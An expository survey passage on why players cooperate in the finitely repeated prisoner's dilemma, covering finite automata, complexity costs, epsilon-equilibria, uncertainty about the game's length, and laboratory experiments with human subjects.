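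Limited memory also supports many outcomes in between. Suppose the players in the 100-round example plan to cooperate only in every tenth round, and to defect forever if the other fails to do so. This takes 11 states, ten to track the cycle and one for the punishment, and each player gets 10 in total. To gain by cheating, a player would have to cooperate nine times and then defect in round 100, which takes 91 states. With fewer states, the most she can get by cheating is 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, by defecting in round 90. So if both players have between 11 and 90 states, cooperating one round in ten is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating in every round.

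Neyman (1998), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that this variety is general. In two-player games, as the game gets longer and the machines get larger, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the full set allowed by the folk theorem, provided that at least one machine is smaller than exponential in the length of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this set includes unequal arrangements, such as the one where ROW averages 1.2 a round and COL 0.2. Under these conditions, the equilibrium payoffs of a long finite game are therefore close to those of an infinitely repeated game between players without memory limits.

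The set of equilibrium payoffs in the folk theorem depends on the payoff each player can guarantee. In many games, a player can guarantee a good payoff only by being unpredictable, and a large enough machine can predict a small one. In matching pennies, one player wins a round if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. A machine playing against a ten-state opponent can guess its next ten moves and the point from which they will start to repeat. In Neyman's method, such a guess succeeds on average at least once in 10,240 attempts, and the larger machine then wins every round. The number of states the larger machine needs grows exponentially with the size of the smaller one. Ben-Porath proved that an advantage smaller than exponential is worth almost nothing in the long run, because the smaller machine can play a long random sequence that the larger one can't learn.

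In the prisoner's dilemma, extra memory cannot make a player's punishments harsher, because permanent defection takes only one state. This is why COL, with unlimited memory, earned only 0.5 more than under full cooperation when ROW had 97 states.

### What happens if the machine need not count

In all these results, the machine has to count the rounds itself. If it could instead read the round number from a clock, its move could depend on both its state and the round. Neyman mentions such automata in connection with a different class of games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-state machine with a clock can play grim trigger for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, so mutual grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium.

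With free clocks, no other cooperative equilibrium is possible either, however small the machines are. The argument that rules out cooperation between perfectly rational players still applies, because the only deviation it needs is to defect from the last round of possible cooperation onwards. Even a two-state machine can do this without extra states, because it can look up the round on its clock.

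Players in Neyman's model thus sustain cooperation because they have no memory left to count rounds after tracking everything else their strategies require. A player with very little memory may still defect from the start if the round number is displayed, while a player with millions of states may cooperate if the pattern of play uses them all.

A signal that marks only the last round does much less harm. Suppose a bell rings before round 100, and neither player has more than 98 states. Both can use grim trigger until the bell and then defect, for a total of 99 each. To gain by defecting before the bell, a player would have to wait until round 99, which takes 99 states. With 98, the best she can do is defect in round 98, for a total of 98.5. Both players know they will defect in the last round, but the unravelling stops there because neither can count to the round before it.

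Cooperation can also survive if only one player has a clock. In the earlier example, COL could already count to 100, so giving her a clock changes nothing. ROW, with 97 states, still cannot count that far, and the two cooperate for 99 rounds as before.

Whether cooperation lasts in a changing population also depends on the available strategies. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar reexamined Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, in which successful strategies became more common over time. He attributed the success of cooperation there to the restricted set of strategies, which gave the game a continuum of cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. In his own simulations of the finitely repeated game, exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

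## Other small departures: costly complexity, near-best play and doubt about the last round

Neyman's model limits how many states a player's strategy can use but puts no cost on states within that limit. In practice, complexity is more often costly than strictly limited. A firm can always write a more elaborate pricing rule, but someone has to maintain it. Adding a cost for complexity supports cooperation in one model and destroys it in another, depending on which part of a strategy is costly. Two other small departures don't involve complexity. Players may settle for slightly less than the best payoff, or they may be slightly unsure how many rounds they will play.

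### When every state costs a little

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies the endlessly repeated game, in which fully rational players can already cooperate. Its players choose the machine with the higher average payoff per round, and prefer fewer states only when two machines earn the same average. This ranking represents a small deduction for every state, including states the machine never enters. The deduction is too small to outweigh any difference in average payoff.

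Even so small a complexity cost stops grim trigger from being an equilibrium. If both players use it, they cooperate for ever, and neither machine enters its punishment state. ROW can delete that state and still average 1 a round. His machine then cooperates whatever happens, so COL can raise her average from 1 to 1.5 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat fails in the same way. Because the threat works, the players never carry it out, so neither has a reason to keep the state needed for it. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

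A threat can survive if the machine also uses its punishing state in normal play. Suppose each machine starts by defecting and switches to cooperation only after the other player has also defected. If the other player later defects, the machine returns to its starting state. Two such machines defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, so each averages 1. A player who switched to constant defection would alternate between 0 and 1.5, averaging 0.75. One who switched to constant cooperation would leave the other machine in its starting state and lose 1 in every round. Neither one-state machine does as well, so the original pair is a Nash equilibrium.

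After round 1, however, neither machine uses the defecting state again. If the players can simplify their machines during the game, both will drop that state, and the problem returns. Rubinstein therefore requires that neither player want a different machine at any stage of play. The only kinds of outcome that then remain in the prisoner's dilemma are permanent defection and taking turns to exploit each other.

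The proof starts by showing that, once play has settled into a repeating cycle, both players must change moves at the same time. If ROW changed his move while COL repeated hers, COL would be using an extra state just to count, and she could drop that state by taking ROW's change as her cue. The cycle can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or mix the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, but it can't include outcomes from both pairs.

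The first pattern can't include any cooperation because the machines couldn't deter defection from it. By this stage each machine has kept only the states it uses in the cycle. If COL defects in a cooperative round, ROW's machine can only jump to another point in the same cycle, so COL's only punishment is to miss the rounds in between. This deters her only if those rounds give her a higher average payoff than the whole cycle does. They must then include another cooperative round, where defection needs the same kind of deterrent, and so on. Eventually these better-than-average stretches join up into complete turns of the cycle, which is impossible because the average payoff over complete turns is the cycle's average.

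Turn-taking survives because the threat that enforces it needs no extra machine states. In the running example, ROW defects while COL cooperates in one round, they swap roles in the next, and each averages 0.25. If COL refuses to be exploited when her turn comes, ROW keeps defecting until she accepts, using the same state his machine uses for his ordinary turn as the exploiter. The players can also take unequal numbers of turns, as long as both average more than 0, but their payoffs always add up to 0.5 a round, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation.

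Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, required only a Nash equilibrium, which lets players keep a state they needed earlier. They found that in symmetric games with two moves each, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix, and that players can always attain those on the main diagonal. In the running example, the main diagonal runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so cooperation is possible again, through machines like the one that opens with a defection. The other diagonal contains the turn-taking payoffs. The folk theorem's other payoffs are ruled out, including averages of 1.2 a round for ROW and 0.2 for COL. This happens however small the fee, which Rubinstein and Abreu call a "striking discontinuity".

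So whether a fee on states rules out steady cooperation depends on whether players can simplify their strategies during the game. Rubinstein doesn't claim that real players behave like this. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021), he calls the automaton an abstract description of a mental process, and says that economic theory can clarify concepts but is not meant to predict the future. The useful concept here is that players who drop whatever they are not using will drop deterrence first.

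### When counting is the only thing that costs

In a finite game, players can also economise on keeping track of the round. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, let each player see the other's previous move at the start of every round, so tit-for-tat can repeat that move without needing memory. They reduce a player's payoff only for using a machine with memory, and show that mutual tit-for-tat can then be a Nash equilibrium even though both players know the number of rounds.

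In the running example, a player gains 0.5 by defecting against tit-for-tat in the last round, but she has to count the rounds to do it. If counting lowers her payoff by 0.5 or more, the gain disappears. A player without memory can't tell round 100 from round 50. She could defect at random and hope to hit the last round, but she would lose on balance, because her first defection is at least as likely to come in each of the two rounds before it, when tit-for-tat still has time to punish her.

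If players discount later rounds, a much smaller charge is enough, because the gain from the last defection is far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, defecting in round 100 is worth 0.18 at the start of the game, and defecting in round 1,000 is worth about 0.00002. Halpern and Pass conclude that, however small the charge for memory, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough. In their example, where defecting on a cooperator gains 2, the charge has to be at least 2δᴺ, where the discount factor δ is above one half and the number of rounds N is more than two.

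Halpern and Pass's model and Rubinstein's both penalize complexity, but tit-for-tat survives only in the first. Rubinstein counts tit-for-tat as a two-state machine, so the ability to punish carries a larger penalty than unconditional cooperation. Halpern and Pass penalize the ability to count rounds but not the ability to react to the previous move. If they added even a tiny penalty for reacting, each player would avoid it by cooperating unconditionally, and the other would then defect. They note that their result holds only if machines as simple as tit-for-tat carry no penalty. A limit on complexity therefore helps cooperation when it makes last-round defection harder to plan, and hurts it when it makes retaliation harder to sustain.

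Halpern and Pass suggest testing whether counting rounds takes people real effort by checking whether they play differently when a display shows how many rounds remain. Halpern and Pass note that competitive swimmers use lap counters even though the numbers involved are small.

An obvious objection to explaining behaviour by its computational cost is that a theorist can make almost any strategy the best one by assigning high enough costs to every alternative. Halpern and Pass concede this, but reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best because switching is a nuisance. The cost they assign to memory is at least a natural one, but someone has to measure it before it can explain behaviour.

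### Players who accept nearly the best payoff

Players may ignore very small gains because changing strategy is a nuisance. This is one way to explain the older idea of an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass point out that any epsilon-equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the nuisance of switching lowers a player's payoff by slightly more than epsilon. This explanation also gives the idea a better foundation. Rubinstein insists in a 2021 essay that a model of bounded rationality should show how people reason, not merely that they fall short of the best choice. A tolerance for small losses doesn't by itself show how they reason.

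Roy Radner applied epsilon-equilibrium to repeated games in his 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In his model, firms choose how much to produce in each of a known number of periods. Firms that settle for nearly best responses can sustain a cartel of any given duration if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. If there are many firms and few periods, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

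In the running example, a player who defects only in the last of 100 rounds gains 0.5, or 0.005 a round. Two grim-trigger players who ignore gains of that size per round can therefore cooperate throughout. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they only need to ignore gains of 0.00005 a round.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, draw a stronger point from Radner's later work on the subject (1986). Suppose COL plans to cooperate up to some round, unless ROW defects first, and to defect from then on. ROW doesn't know which round she has chosen. If he defects only after she does, or in round 100 if she hasn't defected by then, he gets at most 1.5 less than the best he could have done, because she can exploit him only once. If he defects in round 20 against a COL who would have cooperated to the end, he gets 20.5 instead of 100.5. Waiting is therefore nearly the best plan whatever round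 COL has chosen, and a player who accepts a loss of 0.015 a round doesn't need to guess it. When Friedman and Oprea divided a 60-second game into more and shorter rounds, their subjects cooperated more, as this reasoning predicts.

One tolerant player is also enough. If COL exploits a grim-trigger ROW in the last round, as she did when only his memory was limited, he gets 98 instead of the 99.5 he could have got by defecting in round 99. He needs a tolerance of only 0.015 a round to accept this loss.

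### Tolerance near the end of the game

The figure of 0.005 is a single gain of 0.5 averaged over all 100 rounds. By round 100, however, the payoffs from the first 99 rounds are fixed, and defecting raises the payoff of the only remaining round from 1 to 1.5. Very few people who care about payoffs would consider that increase negligible.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, make the same objection for players who discount the future. Discounted to the start of a long game, the gain from defecting in the last round is almost zero, so grim trigger passes Radner's test. Their stricter test compares strategies by their payoffs as valued in the round where the strategies first differ. In their version of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium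 under this test for any tolerance below 1.

In his 1980 article, Radner described a compromise in which players average the gain from defecting over the remaining rounds. With m rounds left, a defection that gains 0.5 is then worth 0.5/m a round, so a player with a tolerance of 0.01 ignores it while at least 50 rounds remain. The table compares three ways of measuring the gain in a 100-round game, assuming that neither player randomises.

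| How players measure the gain | Value of defecting in round 100 | Cooperative rounds possible with a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 rounds | 0.005 | 100 |
| Average over the remaining rounds | 0.5 | 51 |
| Total over the remaining rounds | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the compromise, the players must defect in the last 49 rounds however long the game is, so they can still cooperate in 9,951 rounds of a 10,000-round game. Under the strictest measure, they can't cooperate at all. Both defect in the last round because 0.5 exceeds their tolerance, and backward induction then proceeds as it does for perfect maximisers.

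Under the strictest measure, a small tolerance covers the case where the theorist has the players' payoffs slightly wrong. Mailath and colleagues prove that if a game has almost the same payoffs as the one under study, all its subgame-perfect equilibria pass this test in the original game. Such a tolerance restores no cooperation, which agrees with Weinstein and Yildiz's finding that players who are certain the payoffs are nearly those of the prisoner's dilemma always defect.

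Benoît and Krishna see faults in both kinds of measure, because a small average loss may add up to a large total in a long game, and a small total loss may still be a large part of the payoff that remains near the end. They prove that these faults matter less than one might expect, since some fixed total tolerance is enough for the whole folk theorem, even if players also insist that the average loss be as small as one likes. In the running example, a total of 0.5 is enough. Players can then accept either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the last round, and the difference between the two gives them a credible threat, which the finite prisoner's dilemma otherwise lacks near the end.

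### Why small tolerances go further in smooth games

The jump from no cooperation at a tolerance of 0.49 to every folk-theorem outcome at 0.5 comes from the all-or-nothing choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Firms that set prices or quantities can cooperate partially. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, showed that in smooth games of this sort a very small tolerance supports full cooperation until very near the end, and that behaviour hardly depends on exactly how small the tolerance is.

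A simple game shows why. Each player chooses an amount of help, x, between 0 and 1, which adds x to the other player's payoff and subtracts x²/2 from the helper's. In a single round each player gives nothing, although both would get 0.5 if both gave 1. The players then repeat the game, and each ignores any gain that totals 0.0001 or less over the remaining rounds.

In the last round, each player is willing to give 0.014, because this costs only 0.0001. That help is worth 0.014 to the other player, about 140 times its cost, and the prospect of losing it makes each willing to give 0.17 in the round before. Each will give 0.58 in the round before that to avoid losing the help in the last two rounds, and in all earlier rounds both players give the full amount. If the tolerance is a hundred times smaller, only one more round falls short of full help. With a tolerance of a millionth of a millionth,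 the players still help each other fully until the last five rounds.

Even the strictest measure of tolerance therefore allows cooperation when players can choose how much to cooperate. Benoît and Krishna report a general theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos. If a game has continuous choices and an equilibrium that the players could jointly improve on, the folk theorem holds for any total tolerance above zero, provided the game is long enough and the players are patient. This makes near-best play a much more plausible source of cooperation, or collusion, in pricing and output decisions than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

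### When players are slightly unsure of the last round

Everyone in the models so far knows when a finite game will end. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to make the ending random. In the running example, grim trigger sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is always at least one third. But a random ending usually makes the game's length very uncertain. A game that continues with probability 0.999 after each round lasts 1,000 rounds on average, but about one in ten ends within 105 rounds and one in ten lasts more than 2,300.

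Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that far less uncertainty is enough for cooperation if the players don't share it. In his model, each player always knows the number of rounds to within one. With probability close to 1, both know it exactly, both know that they both know it, and so on for a number of levels proportional to the length of the game. The true number also very rarely differs from its expected value. The players very nearly meet the assumptions of backward induction, and they maximise their payoffs exactly.

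Such precise information can fall short of common knowledge. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, ROW has learned that it will last 99 or 100, and COL has learned that it will last 100 or 101. COL thinks the number may be 101, in which case ROW would have learned "101 or 102". So she can't rule out that ROW thinks it may be 102, in which case she herself would have learned "102 or 103". This reasoning continues indefinitely. Each player knows the length to within one round, but there is no upper limit that both know, both know the other knows, and so on.

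Backward induction reaches back only about as many rounds as the players have layers of knowledge about the last round, so here it doesn't determine play in most of a long game. Neyman proved that with such a departure, Nash equilibria can approximate every outcome the folk theorem allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes range from permanent defection to full cooperation, but the result holds for every stage game.

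Doubt about the last round is the only mechanism here that doesn't require imperfect reasoning. It is also plausible, since people and firms rarely know for certain how often they will meet. Its weakness is that it leaves open which outcome to expect. Neyman's theorem also concerns Nash equilibrium, a weaker requirement than the sequential equilibrium of the 1982 model.

Doubt about the last round is not enough on its own, either. Benoît and Krishna describe work by Bernheim and Dasgupta on games that always have some chance of continuing, though that chance shrinks towards zero. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then unravels, as it did in their own example of a falling discount factor. Smooth games are again different, because players can sustain some cooperation as long as the chance of continuing doesn't fall too fast. It can even halve after every round.

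### How the mechanisms compare

Fudenberg and Maskin suggested judging an equilibrium in a reputation model by whether the commitment type behind it is believable. But Benoît and Krishna show that a single type, a player who is indifferent among all outcomes, can support every outcome of the folk theorem. Such a player is willing to follow tit-for-tat in one equilibrium and the one-in-ten rule in another, so the same small doubt about the opponent's rationality is compatible with either. Cooperation is unavoidable only if the players expect an irrational opponent to follow a particular cooperative rule.

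The table uses the running example. Where it describes cooperation as only possible, permanent defection is an equilibrium as well.

| What changes | How little is enough | Is cooperation forced or only possible? |
|---|---|---|
| One player may be committed to tit-for-tat | Any probability q above 0, if the game has more than about 7/q rounds | Forced, except in a limited number of rounds |
| Players may be committed to some other plan | Any q above 0, if the game is long enough | Forced only as far as the plan includes it, such as one round in ten |
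| A player may be indifferent among all outcomes | Any q above 0, if the game is long enough | Only possible |
| Players have a limited number of states | At most 99 states each for 100 rounds; much larger machines in much longer games | Only possible |
| Each state carries a fee, in the endless game | Any fee | Only possible if players choose machines once; steady cooperation is impossible if they can trim them during play |
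| Memory carries a charge, but reacting to the last move is free | 0.5 in total, or 0.00002 with 1,000 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99 | Only possible |
| Players ignore small gains, averaged over the whole game | 0.005 a round for 100 rounds | Only possible |
| Players ignore small gains, averaged over the remaining rounds | Any tolerance ε, if the game has at least 0.5/ε rounds | Only possible, and not in about the last 0.5/ε rounds |
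| Players ignore small gains, totalled over the remaining rounds | 0.5 | Only possible; below 0.5, impossible unless players randomise |
| The game may end after any round | A chance of at least one third that it continues | Only possible |
| The number of rounds is not common knowledge | Each player knows it to within one round | Only possible |

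## What experiments with people show

Several of these mechanisms predict the same broad pattern in a prisoner's dilemma of known length: players cooperate early and defect near the end. People do play this way, but this alone doesn't show why they cooperate. The most useful experiments change one factor at a time, such as the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player, the length of the game or the size of the temptation to defect.

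### Changing the chance of a tit-for-tat partner

Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the 1982 model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by controlling whom their subjects might meet. Each subject made 200 choices in one of four conditions. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe these conditions in a review of such experiments in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

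| Condition | What each subject played |
|---|---|
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds, changing partners after each game |
| Computer50 | The same, with a 50 per cent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat |
| Computer0 | The same, with a 0.1 per cent chance of facing the computer |
| Strangers | 200 single rounds, changing partners after each round |

Subjects cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers, as the model predicts. By the end of the session, subjects in each of the three repeated conditions cooperated in round 1 more than 60 per cent of the time. The rate stayed above half for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in round 10. Among Strangers, the rate was below 30 per cent in the last ten rounds.

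Cooperation did not differ significantly between Computer0 and Partners, so the one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a computer had no measurable effect. Subjects in both conditions still cooperated significantly more than Strangers did. If they were protecting their reputations, they must have come to the experiment already suspecting that some of the other people would cooperate with anyone who cooperated with them.

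Some subjects seem to have been altruistic. Nobody in the Strangers condition could gain from a reputation, but some subjects kept cooperating through all 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that many people are altruistic, and that the reputations in the repeated games were "well-deserved".

The games were too short for the 1982 theorem to guarantee any cooperation. On the scale of the running example, the payoffs were a = 2.67 and b = −1.33, which puts the theorem's threshold at about 23 rounds even when q is 0.5. The experiment therefore supports the claim that players have an incentive to imitate tit-for-tat, but it doesn't test the theorem's limit on defection. The sample was also small, with 14 people in the Partners condition.

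### Reputation or kindness

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, designed an experiment to separate two explanations of cooperation, reputation building and altruism. Some subjects played 20 single rounds with changing partners, and others played two games of ten rounds. Subjects cooperated in both conditions, but more in the repeated games. The researchers estimated that 12 to 13 per cent of subjects were altruists. They concluded that neither explanation was enough, because purely selfish players would never cooperate in single rounds and altruism could not account for the amount of cooperation in the repeated games.

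Cooperation also declined more slowly within a game than the reputation model predicts. In the second ten-round game, 67 per cent of subjects cooperated in round 1 and 27 per cent still did in round 10, although a selfish player has no reason to protect a reputation in the last round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) later reanalysed these data.

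The kind of altruism matters too, because only altruists who cooperate conditionally give a selfish partner a reason to build a reputation. In this experiment, players earned 800 points each for mutual cooperation and 1,000 for defecting on a cooperator. Against a defector, a player earned 350 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. A player who gets a "warm glow" worth 250 points from cooperating will therefore cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. If the glow is worth 400, the player will cooperate with anyone.

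Conditional altruists alone could also raise cooperation in repeated games. In a single round, an altruist with a modest warm glow may not think cooperating is worth the risk. In a longer game, cooperating once may reveal a like-minded partner for all the remaining rounds. More cooperation in repeated games therefore does not prove that selfish players are imitating cooperative ones.

A lending experiment that Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published in 1988 gave clearer evidence of imitation. Each borrower met eight lenders in turn. Some borrowers earned more by repaying a loan and others by keeping the money, and lenders couldn't see which kind they faced. With practice, borrowers who preferred to keep the money repaid early loans and defaulted more often towards the end, roughly as sequential equilibrium predicts. They repaid more often than it predicts, but this is consistent with the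 theory if lenders believed there was an additional chance of about 17 per cent that a borrower would repay against his own interest.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reached a similar conclusion about the centipede game in 1992. Even after ten games, fewer than 10 per cent of their subjects ended the game at the first move, as backward induction requires. They could explain much of this behaviour with a model in which about 5 per cent of players were altruists and the rest knew that some were.

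A 2015 result from Cox and co-authors is harder to reconcile with the theory. One player moved first in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in theory cooperation depended on that player's doubts about the second. They reduced these doubts by showing first movers how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. The theory predicted that cooperation would fall, but it rose. They explained this with a simpler model, in which each player follows tit-for-tat up to a chosen round and then defects, without working out how the opponent is reasoning.

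### How defection spreads with experience

If people learn backward induction by playing, defection should start at the end of the game and move towards the beginning. Reinhard Selten, who had posed the chain-store paradox, and Rolf Stoecker tested this prediction in 1986. Their subjects played 25 games of ten rounds, changing partners each time. In the first five games, 17.8 per cent of play followed a simple pattern in which both players cooperated until somebody defected, and both defected from then on. That share rose to 95.6 per cent in the last five games.

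In Selten and Stoecker's experiment, the average round in which subjects intended to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, or by about one and a half rounds every ten games. Selten and Stoecker left open whether it would ever reach round 1. Embrey and colleagues point out that Selten and Stoecker had to infer some of these intentions from subjects' written comments, and that the group they averaged over changed from game to game.

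Andreoni and Miller found that players in their Partners condition started defecting later as they played more games. On average, the first defection came in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

Embrey and colleagues resolved the contradiction by reanalysing the choices of 340 subjects from five earlier studies and running a longer experiment. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round, provided the other player does too, and defecting from then on. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 29 to 79 per cent. As stray early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, even if experienced players are choosing earlier thresholds.

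Earlier studies had combined these two changes in a single average. Among pairs who cooperated in round 1 of an eight-round game, the first defection came earlier with experience. After round 1, the most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

The steps are small because the best reply to someone who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. John Kagel and Peter McGee saw this reasoning in the conversations of two-person teams that had to agree on each move. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Subjects move towards the backward-induction outcome without working through the whole argument.

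### What governs the speed

In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues varied both the length of the game and the temptation to defect. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. To compare the conditions, the researchers used a measure of how risky it is to start by cooperating. Suppose a player considers only grim trigger and permanent defection, and thinks the other player will use one of them. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other player is likely enough to use it too, and the break-even probability is

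−b/(N − a − b).

In the running example, it is about 10.5 per cent for a game of ten rounds and 1 per cent for a game of 100. It falls because a longer game makes cooperation more valuable, while a player can still exploit a grim-trigger opponent only once.

| Game | Break-even probability | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Average round of first defection, games 16–30 |
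|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, a = 4, b = −2.83 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 8 rounds, a = 4, b = −2.83 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 3.1 |
| 4 rounds, a = 2, b = −1.42 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 1.7 |
| 8 rounds, a = 2, b = −1.42 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 5.3 |

The researchers chose the payoffs so that two of the games, which differed in length, had the same break-even probability. If people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through many rounds, they should have cooperated more at the start of the eight-round game, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in later games, 57 per cent against 45, may partly reflect length itself, but longer games seem to increase cooperation mostly by making it more valuable.

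To see what might happen beyond 30 games, the researchers estimated how each subject learned from experience and simulated 1,000 games. In the eight-round game with the smaller temptation, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80 per cent, but cooperation in round 5 had fallen to 9 per cent by the end of the simulation. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. When the simulated subjects from the more cooperative game faced the larger temptation, their cooperation also fell below 10 per cent, in fewer than 50 games. The payoffs therefore seem to affect how fast cooperation declines more than differences in how people learn do.

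How much subjects lost by choosing poorly helps explain this. With the smaller temptation and eight rounds, many thresholds earned nearly the same, so subjects had little reason to change. With the larger temptation, defecting in every round was the best plan from the first game to the last. Subjects also learned more slowly, both to cooperate early in a game and to defect late in it, when Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth added randomness to the payoffs without changing their averages.

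### People who kept cooperating for a month

A laboratory session is too short to show whether the decline ever stops. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues therefore brought the same online workers back for 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 people who completed the study each played up to 400 ten-round games, at payoffs equivalent to a = 2 and b = −1.

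During the first week, players began defecting earlier in their games, as in shorter experiments. But after day 7, the distribution of first defections no longer changed significantly from one day to the next. By then 58 players, about 60 per cent, had moved or were moving from full conditional cooperation to defecting in the last few rounds. In at least 80 per cent of their games, the other 36 players, or 38 per cent, kept cooperating for as long as their partners did. They earned less than the others every day from the second day on. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately refused to defect first.

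Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and all the others defect from round 9. A selfish player who defects from round 8 gets 7 from the first seven rounds and 2 from the eighth, for a total of 9 against either kind of partner. If she waits until round 10, she gets 11 against a resilient cooperator and 7 against anyone else, or 8.6 on average. She therefore does better by defecting before the others.

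If the others already defect from round 8, the two plans are equally good, and if they defect from round 7, waiting is better (7.4 against 7). Selfish players then have no reason to defect even earlier, because they would lose too many rounds of cooperation with the resilient cooperators. This fits the thresholds Mao and colleagues observed among the other players, mostly between rounds 7 and 10. If only 20 per cent of players were resilient, by the same calculation the decline could continue to about round 3.

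Mao and his colleagues also used a learning model, which predicted that a large enough minority could stop the decline permanently. But in the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative subjects had only a limited effect. How much the minority matters probably depends on its size and the payoffs. The month-long setting of Mao's experiment may also have encouraged cooperation, since players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, even if they couldn't identify them.

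Conditional cooperators do better when they can find each other. Frédéric Schneider and Roberto Weber let subjects choose how long to stay with a partner, and conditional cooperators were more likely to commit to long relationships. Cooperation was higher when subjects chose the length than when the experimenters set it. Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman found that cooperation rose with experience when subjects could choose partners and learn enough about their past play. However, letting subjects opt out did not raise overall cooperation in an experiment by Esther Hauk and Rosemarie Nagel. Subjects who chose to play cooperated more than those who had no choice, but too many opted out.

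### Mistakes against a known opponent

When people play each other, it is hard to tell kindness and uncertainty from simple error. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) therefore had people play a computer and told them that it would use grim trigger. The subjects also knew the probability that the game would continue after each round. With payoffs equivalent to a = 2, a subject should cooperate in every round if that probability is above one half and defect in every round if it is below.

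In an earlier version of *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) report that only 2 per cent of students, 1 per cent of online workers and 3 per cent of a second group of students, who mostly played longer games, chose the best plan in every game. Only 5, 3 and 8 per cent followed the theory at least 95 per cent of the time, a standard that allowed the first two groups two poor choices out of 48.

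The subjects cooperated more when another round was more likely. In the first group of students, cooperation in the opening round rose from 10 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. But many subjects did not follow a consistent plan. About half of the first two groups, and 40 per cent of the third, cooperated at least once after defecting, although they knew the computer would never cooperate again after a defection.

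Others cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. This could not be the best plan, because the chance of another round never changed within a game. Yet it became more common as subjects gained experience, and it seemed to be more common among those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking.

These results weaken the case that altruism explained cooperation in the earlier experiments. Few people are likely to feel kindly towards a program, yet 10 per cent of the first group of students and 26 per cent of online workers cooperated with it even when the game had only a one-in-ten chance of continuing. Some of the cooperation between strangers in single rounds may therefore be error. Embrey and colleagues cite a similar finding by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and co-authors, who compared how people played a public-goods game with humans and with computers.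 They concluded that misunderstanding explained much of the cooperation that others had attributed to kindness.

### Which mechanism fits best

The evidence best fits a version of the reputation account in which some people really are conditional cooperators and others gain by imitating them for most of the game. Two experiments, one by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens and the other by Luís Cabral and colleagues, separated strategic cooperation from reciprocity and found that the strategic motive was stronger. But some players kept cooperating for a month at a cost to themselves, and they described and defended this policy. Neither error nor self-interest explains their behavior, so kindness is still needed to account for it.

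Experiments support the central idea of the 1982 model better than they support its equilibrium. In the equilibrium, players know from the start how likely each type is and work out how everyone will respond, but subjects change their beliefs over dozens of games and often look only one step ahead. Learning and limited foresight therefore explain the slow spread of defection better than the equilibrium does. Subjects who struggle against a program they know is playing grim trigger are unlikely to be solving a much harder problem when they face another person.

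Limited memory is the explanation that fits the experiments worst. Neyman's machines cooperate because they cannot keep track of the last round, but people can easily count eight or ten rounds. In the later games of the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, people cooperated in only 3 to 4 per cent of their last-round choices. Memory might matter more in games of hundreds of rounds, which these experiments did not test.

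Not knowing which round will be the last increases cooperation. Pedro Dal Bó compared games of known length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length, and found much more cooperation in the first round of the random ones. But this uncertainty can't explain why people cooperate when they know the length.

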